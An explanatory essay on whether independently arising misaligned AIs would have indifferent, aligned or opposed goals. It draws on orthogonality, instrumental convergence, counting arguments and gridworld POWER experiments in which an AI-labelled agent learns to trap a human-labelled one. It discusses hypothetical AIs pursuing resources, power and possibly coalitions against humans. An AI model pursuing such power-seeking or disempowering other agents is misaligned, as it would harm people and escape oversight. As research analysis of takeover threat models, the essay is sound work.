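# Whether the goals of separately arising misaligned AIs would be indifferent to, aligned with or opposed to each other

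## What does it mean for two AI goals to be indifferent, aligned or opposed?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Most writing about the danger from such AIs considers a single AI facing humanity, but many companies train and run AI systems at the same time, so several misaligned AIs could exist together. Their goals might be indifferent, meaning neither AI has any interest in the other's projects; aligned, meaning both want the same thing; or opposed, meaning one wants what the other is trying to prevent. The relation between their goals affects whether the AIs would fight, strike bargains or join forces, perhaps against humans.

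Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists several definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, Joe Carlsmith to unintended behaviour that comes from a fault in a system's objectives, and Leonard Dung to any model whose goals, values or objective differ from the ones its designers wanted. Thorstad points out that a system can be misaligned in a very minor way, for example by putting slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. So if we know only that an AI is misaligned, we know that something is wrong with its goals but hardly anything about what they are. Two misaligned AIs could both have goals close to human ones, or utterly strange ones.

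Some researchers use "misalignment" more broadly. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, a 2024 paper, treats it as a relation among agents of any kind, human or artificial, within a given problem area. Two agents, including two AIs, can then be at odds about one matter and agree about another. An AI can also be misaligned with its developers while its goals are aligned with those of another AI.

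### Final goals and utility functions

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. *Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family and wants cubes only for the money. A mind with the same skill might instead be built so that its calculation of what yields the most cubes directly steers its actions. Cubes would be a final goal for that mind, and telling it that they are boring wouldn't change that.

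In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that it leaves open which goals a particular way of making AIs will tend to produce, and much of the disagreement about misaligned AIs is about that question.

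To compare two goals exactly, it helps to write each one as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. An agent that cares only about paperclips has the utility function U = *p*, where *p* is the number of paperclips in the world, and one that cares only about staples has U = *s*, where *s* is the number of staples. These numbers rank outcomes for a single agent and can't be compared between agents, so a world with five paperclips and seven staples is not "better for" the staple agent than for the paperclip agent. However, as Thorstad notes, it is not obvious that having and optimising goals is a good model of what artificial agents do.

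### The paperclip maximiser and instrumental convergence

The paperclips come from a thought experiment in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, so its top goal is to make paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

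In March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented the paper, Yudkowsky mentioned on a mailing list a machine intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips. It is unclear who thought of the example first. In Bostrom's version, people design the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine whose makers wanted something else, but which ended up with a goal that looks random to a human. In his version, the paperclips stand for any arbitrary thing.

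A paperclip maximiser is indifferent to people, but the means it uses could harm them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because advanced systems would develop certain "drives" unless designers took care to prevent it. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* gives the example of Peelie, a robot whose only goal is to peel oranges. Peelie has reason to remove anything that might block its supply of oranges, and to get money to buy more. The article acknowledges that a powerful machine is unlikely to be built with a single goal like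 that, but the same reasoning applies to more complicated goals.

Resources matter most for the relation between two AIs. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and that it is hard to say when an agent would have enough. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering material to keep checking that it had made 32. It would have no reason to stop if nothing better competed for its effort.

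Researchers dispute how strong a prediction this supports. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predictions of catastrophe require the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees at least some truth in the idea that power is a means to many goals, but thinks the idea may have limited use for prediction, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

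Thorstad's distinction also applies to a pair of AIs. The weaker claim implies that they have competing interests if both could use the same iron. Whether they would act on those interests depends on what else each of them cares about and on what each would lose by fighting.

### Relations between goals, and relations between interests

Two agents' final goals are indifferent to each other when what one agent makes has no value, positive or negative, under the other's utility function, as with U = *p* and U = *s*. Goals are aligned when what furthers one also furthers the other, as when both agents have U = *p*. They are directly opposed when a gain under one is a loss under the other, as when one agent has U = *p* and the other has U = −*p*. A goal with many parts could agree with another on some outcomes and oppose it on others.

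The agents' interests differ from their goals because interests also depend on the world the agents live in. Suppose the paperclip agent and the staple agent share 100 pieces of wire, and each piece makes one paperclip or one staple. If they use all the wire, *p* + *s* = 100, so the staple agent's utility is 100 − *p*, as if it wanted only to prevent paperclips. The minus sign comes from the shortage of wire and appears in neither utility function. If each agent had 100 pieces of its own, both could reach 100. Two goals can therefore be indifferent to each other while the agents that hold them are rivals. Edouard Harris found something similar in small simulated worlds, where agents that did not compete over their final goals tended, on average, to compete over the means of achieving them.

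*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures of cooperation partly by the agents' goals. It calls the failure miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. This helps show that even AIs with aligned goals can get in each other's way, but it doesn't separate indifferent goals from opposed ones. "Different goals" covers the paperclip and staple agents, who would have no quarrel if there were enough wire, and also two agents who disagree about whether there should be paperclips at all. More wire would not settle the second quarrel and may make it worse.

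### The test of separate resources

A clash between two agents is resource rivalry if it arises only because both need the same limited inputs. It is direct opposition if either agent would still object to what the other does even if each had ample matter and energy in a region of its own.

The supposition has to include a permanently sealed border. Bostrom points out that even an AI that cared only about one small volume of space would have reason to build defences around it. Such an AI might well dislike a weapons factory next door, but that dislike would come from fear of a future attack and wouldn't show whether the AI minds its neighbour's final goals.

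It is also hard to say what supply would be "ample" for the agent that never finishes counting its 32 paperclips, so it is better to hold each agent's own supply fixed and vary only the contents of the other region. The comparison should be between that region with the neighbour's products in it and the same region as bare rock. A paperclip maximiser would rather the region were full of paperclips than full of staples, but this is not an objection to staples in particular. It would be just as dissatisfied with bare rock, because in both cases the matter has not been made into paperclips.

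For goals that simply add up value over regions, this takes one line:

U = *f*(own region) + *g*(other region)

If *g* is the same for staples as for rock, the agent is indifferent to staples. If *g* is higher for staples, the agent gains from its neighbour's work. If *g* is lower, the agent objects to that work, and would still object however much matter it had on its own side of the border.

In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, Carlsmith draws a related distinction between competing for resources and having a "meddling preference", a preference about what others do in a space that is properly theirs. He imagines a sect of law-abiding humans who love paperclips and keep neat stacks of them in their backyards. Someone who resents the stacks has a meddling preference, while someone who wants unclaimed land for a different hobby is only competing for resources. Carlsmith's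 category is broader than direct opposition. It includes a strict utilitarian who disapproves of a neighbour's trashy television because Mozart would give more pleasure. If the television gives any pleasure, the utilitarian still prefers it to bare rock, so by the test above the utilitarian's goal is not opposed to it.

Here is the test applied to four pairs of agents.

| The two agents want | Neighbour's region, compared with bare rock | Final goals | Source of any clash |
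|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips; staples | No better or worse for either | Indifferent | Shared inputs: resource rivalry |
| Paperclips to exist, whoever makes them (both agents) | Better for both | Aligned | None in the goals; at most a failure to coordinate |
| More paperclips; fewer paperclips | Worse for the agent that wants fewer | Directly opposed | Whether paperclips should exist |
| Its own survival (each agent) | No better or worse for either | Indifferent | Shared inputs, or danger from each other |

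In the pair that disagrees about the number of paperclips, only one agent objects to what the other does. The agent that wants fewer leaves its own region bare, which takes nothing from its neighbour, but it counts every paperclip the neighbour makes as a loss. That one objection is enough to cause a conflict that more resources will not resolve. If the bare region had originally held paperclips and its owner had melted them down, the neighbour would object too.

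The wording of a goal can be misleading, as the survival pair shows. Both agents could describe their goal as "my survival", but that goal is indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it, so each agent wants a different outcome. Neither gains anything from the other's survival as such. The two agents that want paperclips to exist share a goal in a much stronger sense, because they both want the same outcome.

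The test classifies conflicts by their source and doesn't measure their severity. A paperclip-making agent and a staple-making agent could try to destroy each other over one planet's iron, even though neither objects to the other's products.

### Goals that arise independently

For misaligned systems, two AIs' goals count as arising independently when no one set them to match or conflict. This excludes cases where a developer deliberately gives two systems the same goal or trains one to defeat the other.

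Goals that arise separately can still have common causes. Two companies may train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods, and one system may be a modified descendant of another. Two pupils who never spoke can make the same mistake in an exam because they learned from the same textbook. Separately arising goals therefore need not be statistically independent, since knowing one system's goals may tell you something about the other's. Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity among AI systems as a source of correlated failures, and human data as a source of undesirable dispositions. How closely the goals of present models resemble each other has to be measured.

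### Two arguments about misaligned AIs

If the argument from random goals is right, possible final goals are so many and varied that two misaligned AIs would almost never care about the same things, and each would see what the other made as neither good nor bad. Like the paperclip and staple agents, they would conflict only because both need matter and energy.

The argument from shared concepts is that AIs that learn from the same human data build their goals from the same few concepts, so two of them may well care about the same things. Their goals could then strongly agree, or they could be opposed and conflict no matter how much matter and energy each AI had.

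## Why would randomly chosen goals clash only over matter and energy?

The argument from random goals goes like this:

1. There are a vast number of possible final goals, and each misaligned AI gets its goal by a separate random draw.
2. A typical goal concerns only a small part of what could exist.
3. So what one AI makes is almost always worth nothing to another AI, and does it no harm either.
4. Nearly every goal takes matter and energy to pursue.
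5. So two misaligned AIs are rivals for matter and energy, and for nothing else.

This argument combines claims from several writers. One is the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal is possible. Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Elsewhere in that space is a mind whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical agents such as AIXI (a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power) and as physically possible machines.

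The orthogonality thesis leaves open how any actual AI gets its goal, so the idea that each AI's goal is a separate random draw is an extra assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to making this assumption in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They think the only preferences that are easy to instil with gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, are complex, weird and unintended ones.

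The same supplement illustrates how narrow goals can be with a dialogue between two birds, whose species feels deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird hopes that rich, spacefaring aliens would spend at least a tiny fraction of their wealth on correct nests. The other replies that correct nests would be no priority at all for the aliens, not even a low one, because the question "just wouldn't be inside them".

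The Alignment Forum's entry on the "squiggle maximizer", another name for the paperclip maximiser, describes an AI that makes something humans would consider almost worthless and harms humans as a side effect of consuming resources.

Carlsmith comes closest to stating the whole argument in one place. He says that in Yudkowsky's writing, a conflict between utility functions tends to become a battle over who gets to turn the galaxies into their favourite stuff. If all sides respect basic rules against killing and stealing, he says, what remains looks like "raw competition for resources", as when two countries race to settle empty territory. Carlsmith is writing about humans and agents with other values, and he thinks this picture leaves out a lot of human ethics, but it roughly matches the argument above for two AIs with random goals and no ethics.

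### The geometry of random goals

The step from "many possible goals" to "worth nothing to each other" has a simple mathematical version. Describe the world by *n* features, such as the number of paperclips, the number of staples and the amount of music. A goal is then a list of *n* weights, and the utility of a world is

U = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

where *x*₁ is the amount of the first feature and *w*₁ is how much the agent cares about it. A negative weight means that the agent wants less of that feature, and a zero means that it doesn't care.

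Cosine similarity measures how far two such lists, *w* and *v*, point the same way. Multiply the weights feature by feature, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos θ = (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *wₙvₙ*) / (|*w*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 for full agreement, −1 for full opposition and 0 for no relation.

If each AI's list points in a random direction, with every direction equally likely, we can turn the axes so that the first AI's goal lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random arrow of length 1. That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average is 0. The squares of all *n* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average square of each is 1/*n*. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√*n*.

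With 100 features that is 0.1, and about 95% of pairs of goals have a similarity between −0.2 and 0.2. The chance of a similarity beyond 0.5 in either direction is roughly one in ten million. With 10,000 features the standard deviation is 0.01. (With only a handful of features, strong agreement and strong opposition would both be common.)

Suppose that whoever controls a region can change its contents by a fixed distance in any direction in this space of features. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a limit of this kind in a worked example, where the squares of four features can sum to at most 100. Under such a limit, an agent does best by changing each feature of its region in proportion to the weight it gives that feature.

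Say that the first AI takes over a region that the second AI would otherwise have used. Count the second AI's gains and losses in units of what it could have made of the region itself. It loses 1, because it no longer has the region. It gains cos θ, because that is how far the first AI's changes happen to go its way. The total is

cos θ − 1

With 10,000 features, a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.01 or −0.01, so the total is about −0.99 or −1.01. Nearly all of that comes from losing the region, so what the first AI did with it hardly matters.

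However, the conclusion that random goals are indifferent is safest for AIs of roughly equal size. If the first AI held a hundred regions and the second held one, a cosine of 0.01 would make the first AI's products worth as much to the second AI as everything the second could make itself. With a cosine of −0.01, those products would do that much damage.

### Paperclips, staples and 100 units of matter

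In the standard example, the indifference is exact. If the only features are paperclips and staples, the paperclip agent's list of weights is (1, 0) and the staple agent's is (0, 1), so the cosine between them is 0. Suppose 100 units of matter are within reach, each unit makes one paperclip or one staple, and each agent starts with 50 units.

| What happens | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent uses its own 50 units | 50 | 50 |
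| The staple agent takes 10 of the other's units and makes staples | 40 | 60 |
| The staple agent takes 10 of the other's units and throws them into the Sun | 40 | 50 |
| The staple agent also finds 1,000 units that the other could never reach | 50 | 1,050 |
| The paperclip agent takes everything | 100 | 0 |

The paperclip agent loses just as much when matter taken from it becomes staples as when that matter falls into the Sun. It is indifferent to staples made from matter it can't reach.

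When the paperclip agent takes everything, it melts down any staples it finds. Destroying another AI's products in this way is no evidence that their goals are opposed, because an indifferent agent would do the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why. They study a robot that maximises some of the features a human cares about and ignores the rest, in a world where more of any feature uses up some of a limited supply. They prove that if the robot's work settles into a final state, every feature it ignores ends up at its lowest possible level. If an ignored feature were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use what that frees to increase something it values, so it would not yet have finished.

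### What does "random" mean here?

The calculation above assumed that every direction is equally likely. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much can depend on an assumption like that. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick two random endpoints on the circle, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick a random midpoint inside the circle. The essay concludes that "random" has no meaning until someone describes the sampling process, and that this applies to AI goals too.

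*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes the argument that training will probably produce AIs that secretly plot against their developers because there are more possible AIs of that kind than honest ones. It applies the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of input-output rules that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those rules give wrong answers to other sums. A random draw among them would almost never produce a network that can add, yet trained networks do learn to. If counting fails so badly here, the number of possible goals is a poor reason to think that two trained AIs will have unrelated ones.

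Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal that could be drawn at random. In their view, an AI has many habits that different contexts trigger, rather than a "goal slot" that training fills with one goal or another, and "goal" is a word people use to sum up a pattern of behaviour. If that is right, it makes little sense to talk about the probability of a goal without considering the behaviour in the training data.

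The best reply to the Bertrand objection is that the choice of distribution may not matter much. In the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, one reader points out that almost any way of sampling goals gives human-friendly ones a tiny share, unless someone builds very specific information into the sampling. Two AIs also seem very unlikely to land on the same goal by chance under almost any such distribution.

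A definition from Tarsney makes this reply more exact. He calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. No outcome gets special treatment, so shuffling the utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely function. No range of utility functions is ruled out. The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. He deliberately leaves everything else about the distribution open.

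The shuffling condition is enough to recover the geometry. If two AIs' goals come from separate draws of this kind over *N* outcomes, then given the values in the second AI's utility function, every way of assigning them to the outcomes is equally likely. The correlation between the two utility functions (their cosine similarity after subtracting each one's average) therefore has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(*N* − 1). This holds for any distribution that treats the outcomes alike, including bell curves and lopsided distributions, which makes it a much stronger result than one that depends on a particular way of picking directions.

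But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to write the list of outcomes. If they split "a world full of paperclips" into a thousand worlds, one for each colour of paperclip, a random AI becomes far more likely to have a paperclip world as its favourite.

The other weak point is the assumption that no outcome gets special treatment. Suppose that both AIs' goals are biased in the same direction, and that this shared bias accounts for a quarter of the sum of squared weights in each list, with the rest coming from separate random draws. The average cosine is then 0.25 whether there are 100 features or 10,000, because adding features reduces only the resemblance that arises by chance.

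*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives an example of how a selection process can create such a lean. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet evolution often produces legs. One could add that insects and vertebrates evolved theirs separately, which would almost never happen in a random draw. In the paper's view, counting still gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. Whether training gives different AIs a common lean is a factual question that the mathematics can't answer.

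### Narrow goals and goals that rank everything

Critics find paperclip maximisers unrealistic because such AIs care about only one thing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that obsession with a single goal would confine a system to a very small niche. It says that language models succeed because they adapt to different contexts, and that their answers to different prompts can seem to express different and even inconsistent values.

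The argument from random goals can still hold despite this criticism if the many values come from separate random draws. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each AI cares about exactly one, chosen at random, and is as likely to want less of it as more. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, two AIs care about different features and the cosine is exactly 0. In the remaining case, their goals are either identical or exactly opposite. If each AI instead cares equally about 100 random features, two AIs share one feature on average, and each shared feature moves the cosine up or down by only 0.01. The standard deviation of the cosine is 0.01 in both cases. Giving the AIs more values therefore replaces a tiny chance of total agreement or opposition with a good chance of very slight agreement or opposition.

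Goals that put some weight on everything raise a more serious difficulty. The earlier calculation assumed that an agent could change its region in any direction, so the agent spread its effort over all the features it cared about, but factories usually don't work like that. If a unit of matter makes one unit of any single product, an agent will put all of its matter into the product with the highest weight. How much a second AI values the result then depends on its own weight on that product, not on how similar the two goals are overall.

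With 10,000 weights drawn from a bell curve, the highest is nearly four times the typical size. One AI's favourite product would therefore usually be worth about a quarter as much to a second AI as the second AI's own favourite, or would do it harm on the same scale. With 100 features, the figure is about 40%. The cosines suggest much smaller figures, 1% and 10% respectively. So for goals that rank everything, near-zero similarity doesn't guarantee near-indifference. The argument needs most weights to be zero or close to it.

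The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has studied random goals that are about as broad as goals can be. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every complete way the world could be. He assumes that we expect each world to satisfy Sia equally well, that our uncertainty is symmetrical around that expectation, and that we learn nothing about how much Sia likes one world from how much it likes another. From this, he proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

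Gallow's result implies that randomly chosen goals can clash over more than matter and energy, though he is not writing about pairs of AIs. About half of all possible Sias would prefer a universe in which the neighbour's region is full of staples to one in which it is bare rock. About half would prefer the rock, and hardly any would be indifferent. By the test of separate resources, random goals of this sort would therefore be opposed to the staple-maker's about half the time.

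The obvious reply is that no physical machine could have such desires. Three hundred yes-or-no facts distinguish more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Sia would need a separate number for each world, so a real goal has to be compact. Bostrom also suggests that an agent might delete part of its own utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. So it seems right to set aside Gallow's whole-world desires as a model of real AIs. But a compact goal involves only a limited set of features, and the argument now depends on the two AIs' goals involving different ones.

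### Goals that cover the whole universe

Even a narrow goal can apply everywhere. A paperclip maximiser, for example, wants paperclips in its neighbour's region as well as its own. Carlsmith points out that many ways of valuing the world apply to all of it, regardless of boundaries. It may seem odd to call an agent indifferent when it cares what happens in every region.

It can be indifferent all the same, because a goal may cover every region and still make very few distinctions within each one. To a paperclip maximiser, staples and bare rock are equally worthless. It does want the neighbour's matter, and it would go on wanting it after any division. This is still resource rivalry, but no finite supply would satisfy both sides. (Some writers infer that such agents must fight to the death, which is a further claim.)

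An AI is less likely to be indifferent to other AIs' goals if its own goal concerns a more general feature of the world. An AI that wants the universe to be as cold as possible would object equally to a staple factory and a paperclip factory, even behind a permanently sealed border, because factories give off heat. Its goal concerns only one feature, but almost every other agent's work affects that feature. So random goals would be indifferent to each other only if most of them concerned things that other agents neither make nor destroy as a by-product.

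How common goals like coldness would be again depends on the distribution. If every kind of physical object counts as one possible goal, objects like paperclips and staples vastly outnumber general quantities like heat. But the commenter who defended counting arguments suggested weighting goals by the length of their description, so that shorter ones are more likely. In the language of physics, "heat" has a much shorter description than "paperclip". A distribution that favours simple goals could therefore produce many more AIs that mind what their neighbours do.

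### Does nearly every goal need the same inputs?

If instrumental convergence fails but the other steps hold, two AIs would have nothing to fight about, because neither would care what the other produces or have any use for the other's inputs. Doubts about instrumental convergence therefore weaken the claim that random goals would clash at all, but not the claim that they would clash only over inputs.

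Bostrom argues that mature technology would give AIs with unrelated goals a common need. Today, an AI that calculates pi needs chips and electricity, while one that makes staples needs steel, so the two might hardly compete. With mature technology, both could use the same matter and energy. He argues that they could also acquire more of these resources with very little effort. An AI that could build one self-copying spacecraft could settle a large part of the observable universe using only the resources needed to build that craft, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the AI valued each extra star very little. On this reasoning, rivalry between AIs with unrelated goals should grow as their technology improves.

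The idea also has mathematical support. Tarsney assumes that gaining more of an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, widens the range of results an agent can bring about in every direction. He proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function will then, with probability 1, choose to have the resource and run at least some small risk to get it, because it can always use the resource to shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) describes a related result by Turner and colleagues, which shows that in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for random goals tend to move towards situations that are useful for many goals.

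Gallow is unconvinced. He says it's easy to show that a means to your ends would be useful if you gave up nothing to get it, but the same is true of birthday candles. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would pursue, which also depends on what it would have to give up. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way to the shop.

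In his own model, Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, but he does find that random desires favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or keep more choices open for later. For example, Sia, an agent with random desires, might be offered a prize each day over a long series of days, in a game that ends as soon as it takes one. If Sia can commit to a plan, it will very probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting. Holding plenty of matter would often keep choices open too, but Gallow stresses that having more resources is not the same as having more choices.

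Tarsney and Gallow both start from random goals but reach different verdicts on resources, in large part because their agents care about different things. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and he assumes that the resource helps with all of them. Gallow's Sia may also care about how it reaches an outcome, and might simply dislike gathering iron. Tarsney admits that his assumption involves "quite a bit of idealization" and that real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, which might mean making its achievement more probable.

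Gallow's objection has less force for goals of making something, such as paperclips or digits of pi. More matter lets an agent make more of the product, and its only reason not to gather matter is the time and energy that takes. The step looks sound for AIs that make things on a large scale with advanced technology, but much weaker for an AI with a small task.

An AI's reasons to expand also depend on whether it has rivals. Bostrom's strongest claims about unlimited expansion concern a "singleton", his term for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He notes that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that one that starts late may find everything already taken. If an AI suspects that it has powerful rivals, he says, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for gathering resources in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

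## Does sharing one world turn unrelated goals into rival ones?

The paperclip and staple agents are rivals because the example gives them too little wire. It would be stronger evidence if two agents with unrelated goals came to want incompatible things without a built-in shortage. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But their theorems concern a single agent, and they said they did not yet formally understand if, when or why such an agent would disempower others. Thorstad points out that they gave no extended argument for the conjecture.

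In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents with unrelated final goals in the same small simulated world. They measured whether situations that were useful to one agent tended to be bad for the other.

### POWER for one agent

Their measure of usefulness comes from Turner and colleagues, who call it POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word. Suppose an agent moves from state to state and gets a reward in each, and its goal is simply the list of rewards. The POWER of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have:

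POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the starting state, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent collects from there if it acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, and one two steps away counts γ² times as much. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the credit for starting in a good place, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

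If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and settle there, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, it is 0.9. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer.

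What counts as an option depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing an AI's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent might see all those states as much the same, but in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. Splitting a paperclip world into a thousand colours raises the same problem. It is easy to miss in a grid, which comes already divided into cells.

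### From one agent to two

Stavrianos, whom Alex Turner mentored, had earlier extended POWER to games in which the players' rewards always add up to a fixed total. He proved that the players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only when no player could do better by changing only their own strategy (a Nash equilibrium).

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If both players always choose rock, either could get 1 by switching to paper, so their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can raise their expected score above 1/2, so their powers add up to 1. Power becomes scarcer as the players improve, because each has fewer of the other's mistakes to exploit. But the players in such a game have directly opposed goals from the start, so the result can't show that unrelated goals become opposed.

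Harris and Suo wanted to start from unrelated goals, but this was difficult because how well each agent can do depends on what the other does. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, so "the best each could do" may have no single value. Harris and Suo avoided this problem by having the agents learn one after the other. They call the agents H, for human, and A, for AI, though nothing about H in the grid is specifically human.

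1. Every joint position (H's cell together with A's cell) gets a random reward between 0 and 1 for H, and a separate random reward for A.
2. H learns the best policy for its rewards while A moves at random.
3. The experimenters freeze H's policy, and A learns the best policy against it.
4. They work out how much reward each agent collects from every joint position, and average over many draws of the rewards.

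Each agent's average is its POWER. H is at a disadvantage because it prepared for an A that moved aimlessly and now faces one that has studied H. The experimenters chose this setup to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do.

The last step is to correlate the two agents' POWER across all the joint positions. A correlation of 1 means that the agents always find the same positions useful, and a negative correlation means that positions good for one tend to be bad for the other.

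Two agents on a 3-by-3 grid have 81 joint positions. When both agents had the same rewards, the correlation was exactly 1. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because A was the better player and worked for the same goal. With independent rewards, the correlation fell to about −0.5. H now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. A also had the most POWER in the centre, but H's position made almost no difference to A.

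They also tried mixtures, in which the agents had identical rewards in some draws and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWERs reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. That threshold depends on how the rewards were mixed, but it suggests that a modest resemblance between final goals can cancel this kind of conflict.

### The maze

The larger test used a maze of 31 cells, with 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. At first the agents could pass through each other and share a cell. The experimenters then forbade sharing, which left 930 joint positions. They ran both versions with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), always with independent rewards.

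| Correlation between the agents' POWERs | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Letting short-sighted agents get in each other's way slightly reduced the conflict between them. Two agents in neighbouring cells block each other, which leaves both with less POWER, so both do better to keep apart. This shared interest partly offsets the conflict.

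Two positions with H in the same cell show the change. When the agents could share cells, H had a POWER of 0.680 with A next to it in a corridor and 0.653 with A farther away at a junction, where A had more available moves. When they could not share cells, H had less POWER with A next to it (0.640) than with A at the junction (0.651), because the adjacent A blocked one of H's exits.

For far-sighted agents, the ban had the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and A's POWER was highest when H was in the corridor and A was two steps from being able to trap H there. H's POWER was very low in the same positions. Signs of this blocking appeared quite suddenly as the experimenters raised γ above about 0.9. When A looked less far ahead, it gained no visible advantage from trapping H.

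Harris and simonsdsuo call these results existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. They ran hundreds of experiments and published a handful. In early tests, how A moved while H was learning also affected the results fairly strongly.

### Where does the conflict come from?

The agents conflict even when they can share cells, though they then use nothing up and can't obstruct each other. They conflict because each joint position has its own reward, so every step A takes changes the rewards H gets for the cells around it.

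In a one-step version where H can choose between two cells and A can't move, H takes the better of two random rewards and gets 0.67 on average. If A also chooses between two cells at the same moment, H doesn't know which A will pick. The best H can do is compare the average of two rewards with the average of two others, which gets it 0.62 on average. A has taken nothing from H. H gets less because A is harder to predict, and it would lose just as much if A moved at random.

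A, by contrast, has studied H's frozen policy and knows where H will go. With two choices, A gets 0.67 however many choices H has, which fits the finding that H's position hardly mattered to A. If we give each agent either one or two choices and compare all four combinations, the correlation between their POWERs is −0.17. If A also had to guess, the correlation would be −0.30. So in this version the correlation is negative even without A's head start, though the head start does determine which agent loses out.

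The way the rewards were drawn matters much more. A paperclip maker's reward doesn't depend on where a staple maker is standing. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could still pass through each other, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own cell, so the correlation across all 961 joint positions would be exactly zero.

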